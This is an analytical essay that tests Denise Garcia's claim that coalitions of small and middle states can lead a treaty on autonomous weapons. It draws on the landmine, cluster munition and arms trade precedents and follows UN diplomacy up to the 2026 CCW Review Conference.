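# Small and middle states as leaders of a treaty on autonomous weapons: Denise Garcia's argument from humanitarian disarmament

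## Garcia's claim and the background needed to judge it

Denise Garcia, a professor of political science and international affairs at Northeastern University in Boston, argues that small and middle states can lead the way to a treaty on autonomous weapons, even if the largest military powers object. She bases this on the treaties on landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and the arms trade (2013), which she says coalitions of such states built with campaigners and the Red Cross.

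An autonomous weapon system, which campaigners call a "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and Garcia has followed the talks closely. Born in Brazil and trained in Geneva, she wrote about the campaigns for an arms trade treaty and against cluster munitions in *Disarmament Diplomacy and Human Security* (2011). From 2017 to 2022 she sat on the International Panel for the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of researchers that published reports on the subject. The Forum on the Arms Trade's profile *Denise Garcia* also lists her as vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists who advocate peaceful uses of robotics. Because she takes part in this work as well as studying it, she has unusual access and a stake in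 the outcome.

### Terms and forums

Garcia has used two definitions of the weapon. In 2015 she defined killer robots as systems that pick and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017), an essay for Ethics & International Affairs, she used the scientists' committee's wording, under which the weapon acts "without meaningful human control". Israel's Iron Dome, whose algorithms can launch an interceptor with no human action, meets the earlier definition. Whether it meets the later one depends on what counts as meaningful control. Garcia had listed the usual tests for such control in *Killer Robots* (2015), also for Ethics & International Affairs: the attacker knows the target area and the aim of the mission, a human deliberates before lethal force is used, and someone is accountable for the result.

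Humanitarian disarmament means making weapons law that puts preventing human suffering above military advantage. Garcia describes traditional arms control as mostly regulating weapons, guided by military necessity and economic benefit.

Small and middle states are those that lack great military power and seek influence through diplomacy, coalitions and law. The phrase covers very different countries. *Strained missions*, a paper on small-state diplomacy over autonomous weapons, treats small states as a separate group on the grounds that new developments in the international system threaten their security more than that of middle and great powers.

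Diplomacy on autonomous weapons takes place in two UN forums with very different voting rules. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty concluded in 1980 that has 128 parties. Most of its substance is in protocols, legally binding agreements that each cover one kind of weapon. The parties negotiate these protocols together and then join them separately. A 1995 protocol, for example, bans blinding laser weapons. Many governments want a new protocol on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2021) recorded that demand from an informal group of ten that included Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone.

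The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The same rule governs the expert group on autonomous weapons, which is open to all parties and held its first session in November 2017. Garcia reported in an essay that year that more than 100 states wanted a binding instrument and that the session could agree only to keep talking. She concluded that negotiations should move to a forum that decides by majority. However, all the major weapons producers belong to the CCW, a large advantage that she also acknowledged.

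Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. Disarmament proposals go first to the Assembly's First Committee and then to the full Assembly, which can adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. For many resolutions a simple majority is enough. Assembly resolutions on disarmament are non-binding recommendations, but the Assembly can also convene negotiations and adopt the text of a treaty by vote. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty this way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on it. A treaty adopted by vote binds only the states that join it, so a major power that cannot block the text can still stay out.

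Willing states can also negotiate outside both forums, under rules they choose. States negotiated the landmine and cluster munition treaties this way.

### What Garcia means by a humanitarian security regime

The theory behind the claim comes from Garcia (2015), *Humanitarian security regimes*, an article in the journal International Affairs. Scholars of international relations use "regime" to mean a set of shared rules and expectations that guides how states behave on an issue such as trade or the environment. Garcia argued that scholars had overlooked a type of regime that concerns weapons and war and whose chief purpose is to reduce suffering. The standard account explains a regime by its usefulness to the states that design it. Garcia thinks this account fails for the landmine ban and its successors, because the benefits go to everyone and above all to victims.

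Such a regime has three distinguishing features. First, its goals concern effects on people, so success means fewer casualties and better lives for survivors, regardless of the military balance. Second, the International Committee of the Red Cross is a constituent part of the coalition. Other scholars had counted it as one campaigner among many, but Garcia disagrees because of its legal authority and its access to armed forces. Third, the regime rests on existing humanitarian law, in particular the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive harm.

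Garcia's account of how a regime comes about is fairly mechanical, so it can be tested. It starts with authoritative evidence that a problem exists. Red Cross doctors, for example, documented mine injuries around the world in the early 1990s. Activists use the evidence to strip the weapon of its legitimacy. A "champion state" then takes up the cause, usually because non-governmental groups have persuaded it, and presses other governments. A core group from several regions joins it. The group drafts a General Assembly resolution or takes the talks out of the usual UN channels, and it hosts meetings to keep up momentum. Hesitant governments feel the pressure because they care about being seen as law-abiding members of international society.

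Garcia names Canada as the champion of the landmine ban, in a core group with Austria, Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, Mexico, South Africa and the Philippines. She credits middle powers with setting the agenda for that ban. She names Norway as the champion of the cluster munitions treaty and the United Kingdom, a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the Security Council, as the champion of the Arms Trade Treaty. Mexico led the states that took the Arms Trade Treaty's text to a vote at the end of the process.

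Garcia's list of "like-minded core states" for cluster munitions is stranger. It includes Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, and their main preoccupation, in her words, was "continuing joint military operations with the United States". That description seems to fit a group protecting its alliances better than one pushing for a ban.

Garcia's evidence also calls for some caution. She spent a month each summer for five years among diplomats, campaigners and UN staff in Geneva, and several of her causal claims, including the one about Norway's leadership, rest on private conversations that readers can't check. She names the Norwegian ambassador Steffen Kongstad among the individuals who mattered most on cluster munitions, and thanks him in the acknowledgements for his support and comments. Her account may still be right, but it is largely that of people who took part and got the result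 they wanted.

All three cases Garcia examines in detail are also successes. She goes on to discuss campaigns still under way, including those on nuclear weapons and killer robots, but no campaign that had the same features and failed. The article can therefore show that champions and core groups were present when treaties succeeded, but not how often such groups try and fail.

### The 2023 book and the appeal to Washington

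Garcia's case for a treaty on autonomous weapons began with a concern about gaps in existing law. In *Future arms, technologies, and international law*, Garcia (2016) noted that states must review new weapons for legality but that only a handful do so regularly. Garcia called a treaty of preventive prohibition the surest way to govern lethal autonomous technologies.

*The AI Military Race* (2023) places that treaty within a wider theory of "common good governance", in which governments and other bodies work together to create public goods for all peoples. They do this through "transnational networked cooperation", which requires authoritative knowledge, precautionary frameworks, communities of experts, transnational advocacy networks, and cooperation to promote urgency. Allison Pytlak, reviewing the book for Global Policy, took a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons to be Garcia's central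 call to action. Pytlak was a sympathetic reader, having served on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Networks of scientists, campaigners, international organisations and willing governments would work towards the treaty, drawing on earlier cooperation on reducing distrust and acting before harm occurs.

The book's framework only partly supports the claim that small and middle states should lead. Its five requirements do not include a champion state or a core group, and some of its precedents are evidence against the claim. Garcia draws lessons from the protection of outer space and Antarctica, but the United States and the Soviet Union did most of the bargaining over the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and the United States called the conference that produced the Antarctic Treaty. The claim is based much more on the 2015 article and on a recent chapter in *Global Catastrophic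 Risks 2026*, where Garcia (2026) expects middle powers and small states to "continue leading international efforts to develop norms".

Garcia originally argued that the United States should take the lead in drafting a ban. *The Case Against Killer Robots* (Garcia, 2014), published in Foreign Affairs in May 2014, days before the first UN talks, appealed to American interests. It argued that the United States would gain moral legitimacy and might otherwise "lose the battlefield advantages that it counts on now", a line Gizmodo quoted at the time. *Killer Robots* (Garcia, 2015), in the journal Global Policy, repeated the appeal and warned that the weapons would spread to tyrants and armed groups.

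Garcia held both views for a while, since her appeal in Global Policy and her article on humanitarian regimes both appeared in their journals' first issues of 2015. In 2017 she proposed a mixture of the two, with a permanent member of the Security Council "such as France" as champion, working with middle powers in Europe and Latin America. The clearest shift came in 2019, when she reworked the Foreign Affairs piece for Global Challenges as *Welcome to the World of Killer Robots*. The new version omits the sentence asking Washington to lead, describes the United States and Russia as states "dragging progress", and ends with an appeal to the international community.

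Garcia still calls on the United States to act. In 2023 she told Northeastern Global News, in *Military AI*, that the country should develop standards that keep humans firmly in control of battlefield decisions. Her later work is therefore largely compatible with her earlier view. She still welcomes leadership by a great power but no longer counts on it.

### The argument in four premises

Garcia's claim needs four things to be true.

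1. Coalitions of small and middle states drove the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and the arms trade. Garcia states this outright for landmines, and for cluster munitions she has Norway leading. Her own account of the Arms Trade Treaty fits less well, with Britain as champion and the United States voting in favour at the end.

2. They succeeded by a method that others can repeat. Garcia presents the sequence from evidence to champion to core group as a model and applies it to other weapons, so she is committed to this. She also sees the main difficulty: where a weapon has seen little or no use, there are few victims to point to, and the work becomes "substantially harder". The argument further needs opponents who don't learn, and Garcia leaves that unstated. *Changing History*, a study of innovation in arms control, found that after the landmine ban larger sceptical states worked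 to narrow the scope of later agreements, with some success. There is an awkward precedent as well. The ban on blinding lasers, which Garcia counts as a humanitarian security regime, is the closest parallel to a preventive ban on autonomous weapons, and it came out of the CCW under the consensus rule.

3. A coalition of the same kind exists for autonomous weapons and can use that method. Garcia states part of this. In 2015 she judged that the campaign against killer robots already met most of her conditions, and in the 2026 chapter she credits coalitions of middle powers and small states with two summits on military AI, in 2023 and 2024. Those summits produced voluntary principles on responsible use, which is a long way from a ban. The unstated step is that governments willing to sign principles, or to vote for a resolution, would also negotiate a binding treaty over the objections of their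 allies. Human Rights Watch's *Alternative Processes for Negotiating a Killer Robots Treaty* (2022) urged them to do exactly that, on the model of earlier humanitarian disarmament treaties.

4. The resulting treaty would matter even if major military powers stayed out. Garcia states this firmly, and borrows a Geneva campaigner's line about the states that stay outside: "the treaty will join them." The mechanism is stigma, disapproval strong enough to affect even states that have not joined. One of her examples is weak. She offers American restraint on blinding lasers as the conduct of a non-party, but the United States had joined that protocol in 2009, six years before the article appeared. She has since grown more careful, and warns in the 2026 chapter that talks in the General Assembly "may fail to get the major military powers' buy-in". What the argument also needs, and Garcia does not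 spell out, is that stigma can attach to a weapon whose defining feature is hard to see. A landmine is recognisable when someone digs it up. A drone that chose its own target can look exactly like one that a pilot steered.

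## Who drove the landmine, cluster munition and arms trade treaties

Small and middle states did most of the diplomatic work on the landmine and cluster munition treaties. Britain led the arms trade treaty effort, and the talks were delayed until the United States agreed to take part. Garcia's first premise therefore holds for two of her three cases.

### Landmines

The landmine ban grew out of disappointment with the CCW. The convention's parties ended their first Review Conference on 3 May 1996 with stricter rules on mines but no ban, although more than 40 governments already wanted one. States could still lay long-lived mines inside marked and guarded areas, and could delay meeting some of the new standards for nine years. The Red Cross called the result "woefully inadequate", as Borrie (2009) recounts in *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the cluster munition treaty that begins with landmines.

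During 1996, diplomats from a few pro-ban states met campaigners privately in Geneva to plan their next steps. Borrie lists the same core group of states as Garcia, plus Germany. No existing forum suited them, because the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing negotiating body, also worked by consensus. That October, Canada hosted a meeting of sympathetic governments in Ottawa. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed the meeting by inviting them all to return before the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Maslen and Herby (1998), two members of the Red Cross delegation at the final talks, recall in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that the invitation surprised the governments present. Only about 50 governments had publicly backed a worldwide ban.

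Austria drafted the landmine treaty. It circulated a first text within weeks, hosted 111 governments in Vienna in February 1997 and revised the text twice. Germany held a meeting on verification, and Belgium hosted a conference in June at which 97 states signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban. Norway hosted the final negotiations, which opened in Oslo on 1 September under a South African chairman, Jacob Selebi. Under Norway's rules, only states that had signed the declaration could vote, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputed points.

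The United States decided in August 1997 to attend the conference on the landmine treaty. It wanted to keep its minefields in Korea and the devices on its anti-tank mines that effectively worked as anti-personnel mines. The conference ran a day longer than planned while senior American officials telephoned other governments, and even Canada wavered. The Americans found little support and withdrew their proposals on 18 September. The conference adopted the treaty that day without a vote, and 121 governments signed it in Ottawa in December. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out.

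Campaigners and the Red Cross also changed what the treaty covered. The CCW's definition applied to mines "primarily designed" to explode near a person, which left room to argue that a mine had some other main purpose. Both groups pressed for the word "primarily" to be removed, and Austria's second draft dropped it. Campaigners also secured a commitment to help survivors, which the early drafts had lacked.

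### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition scatters explosive submunitions over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. Israel fired large numbers of cluster munitions into southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006. At the CCW's Review Conference that November, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden proposed a binding instrument. Britain put forward a much weaker text, worked out with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, that offered one more meeting of experts. The conference adopted the British text, and Mexico formally dissociated itself from the outcome. As in 1996, the CCW reached consensus on a result that supporters of a ban thought inadequate.

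Norway's ambassador, Steffen Kongstad, had already been sounding out possible partners over lunches in Geneva, and Norway had kept its name off the six-state proposal to avoid being tied to a CCW process. On the closing day, 17 November, Kongstad told the conference that Norway would host a meeting in Oslo to start a separate process.

Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, lists the core group as Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru. Garcia's list of "like-minded core states" seems to combine this group with the "like-minded", which makes her case look weaker than it is. The "like-minded" were a separate group, mostly American allies, who worked together in 2007 and 2008 to exempt some of their own weapons and to protect joint operations with American forces.

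Forty-nine states attended the Oslo meeting in February 2007, and 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Peru, Austria and New Zealand hosted the next rounds. Attendance reached 138 states in Vienna that December as developing countries joined, many of them from outside the CCW. In Wellington the American allies tried to get their amendments into the draft, but the New Zealand chairman, Don MacKay, refused. Costa Rica, Indonesia and Lebanon were prominent in a bloc that opposed any exemptions, which the core group's diplomats called the "teetotallers".

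Ireland hosted the final conference in Dublin, where the rules again allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. Britain had fought to keep a rocket fired from its Apache helicopters, but two days before the conference ended, Gordon Brown's government gave up all its cluster munitions. By then the Irish hosts were confident of a treaty with or without Britain, and worried more that other allies of the United States would stay out if Britain did. On 30 May 2008 the 107 participating governments adopted the text without a vote. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan had stayed away from the process.

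America's allies got its concerns into the text anyway. Article 21 lets parties carry out joint operations with states that may use cluster munitions. The treaty also exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one can find a single target and will disable itself when it fails, subject to limits on weight. This exemption covers one German and one French-Swedish artillery shell. Norway had suggested the weight limit, and by that stage it was more accommodating than Austria or Mexico.

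The exemption would have been much wider without campaigners. Several governments wanted to keep submunitions with a self-destruct mechanism, such as the M85, which Israel had used. Norwegian People's Aid, Norway's defence research establishment and a British bomb-disposal expert examined M85 remnants in Lebanon and found that the weapon failed far too often. The Red Cross told the Vienna conference that some governments were misusing its advice to justify exceptions.

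Most of this account comes from an insider's history by Borrie, who had been a New Zealand disarmament diplomat and had worked for the Red Cross. Norway paid for the book, but it includes things the winning side might have preferred to leave out, such as Norway's late softening and the campaigners' quarrels in Dublin, which makes it easier to trust.

### The arms trade

Costa Rica has a good claim to have been the first state behind the arms trade treaty. Its former president Óscar Arias led a group of Nobel peace laureates who called for controls on arms sales in the 1990s, and Amnesty International and Oxfam later built a campaign on the idea. But the proposal gained momentum only when Britain adopted it in March 2004. The next year Britain widened it from small arms to all conventional weapons. In December 2006 the UN General Assembly voted by 153 to 1 to start work on a treaty, with the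 United States voting against. Britain had drafted the resolution with Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Finland, Japan and Kenya.

With a majority that size, the sponsors could have pressed ahead, but they chose to wait. According to *Changing History*, they thought a treaty without either of the two largest exporters, the United States and Russia, would lack legitimacy and might not work. The United States gave its support in late 2009, on condition that negotiators decided by consensus. To keep that support, they also made the wording more flexible and left out any rule on supplying armed groups.

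The first conference on the arms trade treaty broke down in July 2012 because the United States wanted more time. A second produced a text that the United States accepted, but Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it on 28 March 2013. Mexico then led a group of states in taking the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3. Russia, China and India were among the 23 states that abstained. China joined the treaty in 2020, while the United States signed but never ratified it.

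The Arms Trade Treaty is a weak example of small states acting alone. A permanent member of the Security Council sponsored it, and the United States, the world's largest arms exporter, had years to shape it and liked the resulting text. Mexico's move was bold, but it had to override only Iran, North Korea and Syria, which was much easier than overriding the United States would have been.

Of the four states most often cited in support of the claim, none played a leading part in all three treaties.

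| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Arms trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Core group; hosted the final conference and set its rules | Launched the process; hosted the first conference; paid for delegates from poorer states | Backed the idea after Britain and France |
| Austria | Core group; wrote the drafts; hosted the Vienna meeting | Core group; hosted the Vienna conference; passed its own ban; resisted exemptions | No distinct role in the accounts by Garcia or *Changing History* |
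| Mexico | Core group; a vice-president of the final conference | Core group; rejected the CCW outcome; hosted 22 states of its region | Led the move to a General Assembly vote |
| Costa Rica | Not listed in the core group | Hosted a regional meeting; opposed all exemptions | Arias's initiative; co-wrote the 2006 resolution |

Costa Rica did most on the arms trade treaty, which small states led less than the other two. Canada, which isn't among the four, set the deadline for the landmine ban, pushed for it politically and hosted the signing ceremony.

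### Leaving the consensus forum

In all three cases, the sponsors eventually stopped waiting for everyone to agree. The landmine text came 503 days (about sixteen and a half months) after the CCW conference closed in May 1996, and the cluster munition text came 560 days (about eighteen and a half months) after Norway's announcement. The General Assembly adopted the arms trade text only five days after consensus was blocked, but it was voting on a finished document and had started the work more than six years earlier. A coalition that leaves the CCW without an agreed text would probably need about a year and a half to produce one.

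The sponsors of the landmine and cluster munition treaties changed the voting rule and also restricted who could take part, by requiring states to sign a declaration before joining the final talks. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist writing about Garcia's article on the blog Duck of Minerva, thinks the distinctive power of disarmament campaigns is that they make new norms, often by keeping out the states that would veto them. The two-thirds rule was a safeguard against obstruction by the states that did take part. Nobody ever invoked it, but American allies fought over the status of their amendments in Wellington partly because they feared a vote in Dublin. Sponsors cannot restrict participation this way in the General Assembly.

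Some earlier failures help to test whether leaving consensus explains the success or whether coalitions this determined would have won anyway. Sweden and six other states proposed a ban on cluster munitions in 1974. The proposal had thirteen supporters by 1976, but they dropped it for lack of consensus. In 2001 Canada and other middle powers worked closely with campaigners on small arms, at a UN conference that decided by consensus. American opposition helped to reduce the outcome to a non-binding programme against illicit trade. Committed small states backed both efforts, which stayed within the consensus rule. But the efforts also differed from the successes in other ways. The 1974 proposal came during the Cold War, and *Changing History* attributes much of the later success to the Cold War's end. Small arms are standard equipment for every army and police force. These failures therefore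 fit Garcia's second premise but don't settle whether it is true.

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) adds a later case, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A conference called by the General Assembly adopted it under a two-thirds rule, with one state voting against and one abstaining. Austria and Mexico were again in the core group, and no nuclear-armed state took part. The method seems to produce treaties fairly reliably if the sponsors are willing to proceed without the states that own the weapons.

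Even sympathetic governments find it hard to take that step. In March 2006, eight months before Norway's announcement, campaigners invited Borrie to a meeting in London to play devil's advocate. He compared those trying to reform the CCW to Charlie Brown, who keeps running up to kick a football that Lucy pulls away, and told the campaigners to be ready to work elsewhere. The Irish and Swedish diplomats reacted strongly because they didn't want anyone to undermine the CCW, but two years later Ireland hosted the conference that adopted the ban.

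### Disputes over the credit

Some scholars doubt that these treaties went against the powerful. Cooper (2011), in *Humanitarian Arms Control and Processes of Securitization*, argues that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions succeeded because they fitted the arguments Western governments were already using to justify humanitarian intervention and a new generation of high-tech weapons. The bans covered a few crude weapons and did nothing to discredit precision weapons. Cooper adds that governments meanwhile came to treat the trade in major weapons as less of a security problem.

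The exemption in the cluster munition treaty is good evidence for this, since it protects exactly the sort of advanced shell Cooper has in mind. Landmines were cheap and of modest military value, and some of their makers expected to earn more from clearing them. Yet the United States lobbied hard against important parts of both treaties and joined neither, which would be surprising if they suited it. Cooper's argument helps explain why Britain, France and Germany could sign. It does less to explain how the treaties came about, given that the CCW, where those governments and the United States had much more control, had produced so little.

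If Cooper is even partly right, autonomous weapons will be harder to ban, because a ban would have to overcome the argument for precision that Cooper says helped the earlier bans. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States, Russia and India told the CCW's expert group in July 2022 that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties.

Stavrianakis (2018), in *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world*, makes a sharper criticism of the arms trade treaty, contending that liberal democracies have used it mainly to make their own exports look legitimate. Britain, its chief sponsor, is a party and still supplied arms to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen. The treaty also doesn't restrict what governments buy at home. Defenders can point to its ban on transfers for use in genocide or war crimes, and to its requirement that states weigh the risk of gender-based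 violence. Stavrianakis cites milder critics, Matthew Bolton and Katelyn James, who see the treaty as a blend of what campaigners, developing countries and the big exporters each wanted. Garcia replies to sceptics that new norms can restrain even states that don't join a treaty, but this doesn't address the criticism of Britain, which did join.

Some of the leading governments may also have had commercial motives. They already held their own arms companies to humanitarian criteria, and according to *Changing History* they wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules. That is a good reason to support a treaty, but it isn't the altruism Garcia describes.

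Others would credit campaigners before any government. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's official history, *Adoption of the Convention*, attributes the treaty's success largely to advocacy by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and the Red Cross, working with the core group. The dates support this account, since the campaign began in 1992 and the president of the Red Cross called for a ban in February 1994, before Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995. Governments and campaigners shared the lead more evenly on cluster munitions. The campaigners had few national branches when Norway told them how fast it wanted to move, and they had to reorganise to keep up. Governments were the main advocates of the arms trade treaty.

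Garcia could accept nearly all of this, since in her model the activists come before the champion state. But Canada and Norway could call a treaty conference, which campaigners could not do themselves. Each country announced its first meeting as a disappointing CCW Review Conference ended.

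## What the coalition on autonomous weapons has achieved at the United Nations

There is a coalition of small and middle states on autonomous weapons, as Garcia's third premise requires, and several of its members also built the earlier treaties. It has won four First Committee votes in a row by very large margins, but it hasn't yet persuaded the CCW to start negotiating a treaty. At the November 2026 Review Conference, its members gave up the word "negotiate" on the last night and got two more years to draft a text whose legal force is undecided.

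### Eight years of talks

From 2014 to 2022, diplomats discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW without a mandate to negotiate. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and created the expert group at the Review Conference of December 2016. In *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors UN meetings, blamed those two countries for the meagre result of one session, where they had objected to references to human control. The next Review Conference, in December 2021, also failed to agree on negotiations. The expert group met for ten more days in 2022, according to its report (Group of Governmental Experts, 2022).

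### Four resolutions in the General Assembly

The coalition responded by building support outside the CCW. In 2022, 70 states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, as Stop Killer Robots, a network of campaign groups, recalled a year later. In February 2023, Costa Rica hosted a regional conference where more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries endorsed the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. In September, 15 Caribbean states endorsed their own declaration in Trinidad and Tobago, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria also hosted conferences, and Stop Killer Robots (2024) praised their leadership. This closely matches Garcia's model, which predicts that states from several regions will host meetings to keep up momentum.

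In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly asked governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, which gave the coalition a deadline. Austria introduced the first General Assembly resolution on the subject that autumn, with Italy and countries from several regions as co-sponsors. The resolution cited "serious challenges and concerns" and asked the Secretary-General to report on governments' views but, as Atlas of Wars noted, did not call for negotiations. It received 164 votes in the First Committee and 152 in the full Assembly.

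The second resolution, in 2024, set up informal consultations in New York. The First Committee approved it on 5 November by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on 2 December by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The consultations took place in May 2025 and were open to every UN member, including the many that don't belong to the CCW. Afterwards, Stop Killer Robots urged governments to return to New York and adopt a more ambitious resolution that set the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026.

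The 2025 resolution was more cautious, asking the CCW to finish its preparatory text "with a view to future negotiations". It passed the First Committee on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee approved the fourth resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no, and China abstained. In 2023 and 2024 the full Assembly held its own vote in December.

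Each resolution is voted on twice, first in committee and then in the full Assembly, which can suggest trends that aren't there. Between 2023 and 2024 the yes votes fell by three in the committee and rose by fourteen in the full Assembly, probably mostly because of attendance. The post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the five votes gained between the two stages in 2024 to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. Support has been high and roughly flat since the start, but the opposition has changed more. Five states voted no in 2026, up from three in 2024, so at least two had hardened their position.

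The resolutions became more demanding each year, and the fourth was the first to call for negotiations. Its key line asked parties to the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" covering these weapons (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). An "instrument" need not be binding, so the wording leaves room for governments that would accept only a voluntary document. The resolution also sent the matter back to the CCW, although the Assembly could have convened negotiations itself by majority vote.

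A yes vote therefore committed a government to very little. The vote was for action in a forum where the United States and Russia could each block it, so even a government that didn't want to quarrel with Washington over a treaty could vote yes and expect a veto to prevent that quarrel. Voting yes did mean disagreeing with the United States in public, which is some evidence for premise 3. But the premise requires governments to go on to negotiate a binding treaty over their allies' objections, and the vote didn't test whether they would.

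### What the expert group agreed

The CCW's parties had meanwhile moved the expert group a little closer to a text. In November 2023 they told it to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". According to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing published by Netherlands and You, this was the group's first three-year mandate and ran until the 2026 Review Conference, though the parties hoped it would finish by the end of 2025.

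It didn't finish by then. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Two months later, the annual meeting of the CCW's parties lasted 31 minutes. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report, which set the dates of the 2026 sessions.

The expert group adopted its elements on 4 September 2026. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of them and of the Review Conference's final document. The elements describe an autonomous weapon system as a weapon combined with technological components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. The definition excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific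 target and the timing. States should operate such weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and responsibility for using them can't pass to the machine. States should also limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. Other measures deal with biased data and with operators who trust a machine too readily.

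These are sensible rules, and agreement on them among 128 parties, including the United States and Russia, is the coalition's most solid result in the CCW. But they add very little to what existing law already implies. The Red Cross complained that the group had mostly restated general principles and had not agreed on what to prohibit. It particularly wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban had wide support but was left out of the final text. According to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, American and Russian delegates had spent the September session deleting or weakening provisions that most others supported.

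### The rival plans for a mandate

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the CCW negotiate a protocol within a year. Their plan set aside twenty-five days over three sessions in 2027 and required a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting. It didn't specify any prohibitions, and left the remaining disagreements for the negotiators. The expert group had only ten days in 2026, and the increase would be a heavy load for a mission with few diplomats.

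Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower version on 23 October, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end. Schialer was due to chair the conference committee responsible for the subject, so he was seeking a text that others could accept. Peru had belonged to the core group on cluster munitions.

The United States wanted a voluntary document. Under its plan, the expert group would meet for ten days a year, finish a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the next Review Conference in 2031. Stop Killer Robots backed a one-year deadline and said in advance that states should reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or left the outcome unspecified.

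### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they couldn't formally review how the convention was working. They carried on with the mandate anyway, mostly in closed meetings.

A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces what happened to its wording afterward.

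| When | What the draft would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", with every option still in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then a partly binding instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
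| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning, the treaty's supporters had given up the promise of a binding result, leaving only a negotiation that might or might not end in law. Russia refused even that, and its head of delegation reportedly lacked instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia also objected to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, so it was removed. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP that some countries, which he did not name, had rejected "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate" (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026).

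The final document requires the expert group to produce, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group must also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. The group's report, due at the 2028 annual meeting, will recommend the text's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet for ten days a year. Its 2027 sessions run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September, and the chair will brief the parties at their meeting from 10 to 12 November.

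Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Switzerland had chaired the conference, so a favorable assessment was to be expected. Løvold, who is sympathetic to a treaty, thinks Russia and the United States got what they wanted.

Løvold is closer to the truth but overstates it a little. The United States had asked for an explicitly voluntary document and five years to work on it, and it got neither. The 2028 deadline comes from Schialer's plan, and the ten days a year come from the American one. The expert group also moves from listing elements to writing the instrument itself. But the new mandate again avoids prejudging the nature of the text, so the parties have made no progress since 2023 on the question that matters most to the coalition.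 In 2028, after two more years of work, any party will still be able to block a recommendation for a protocol.

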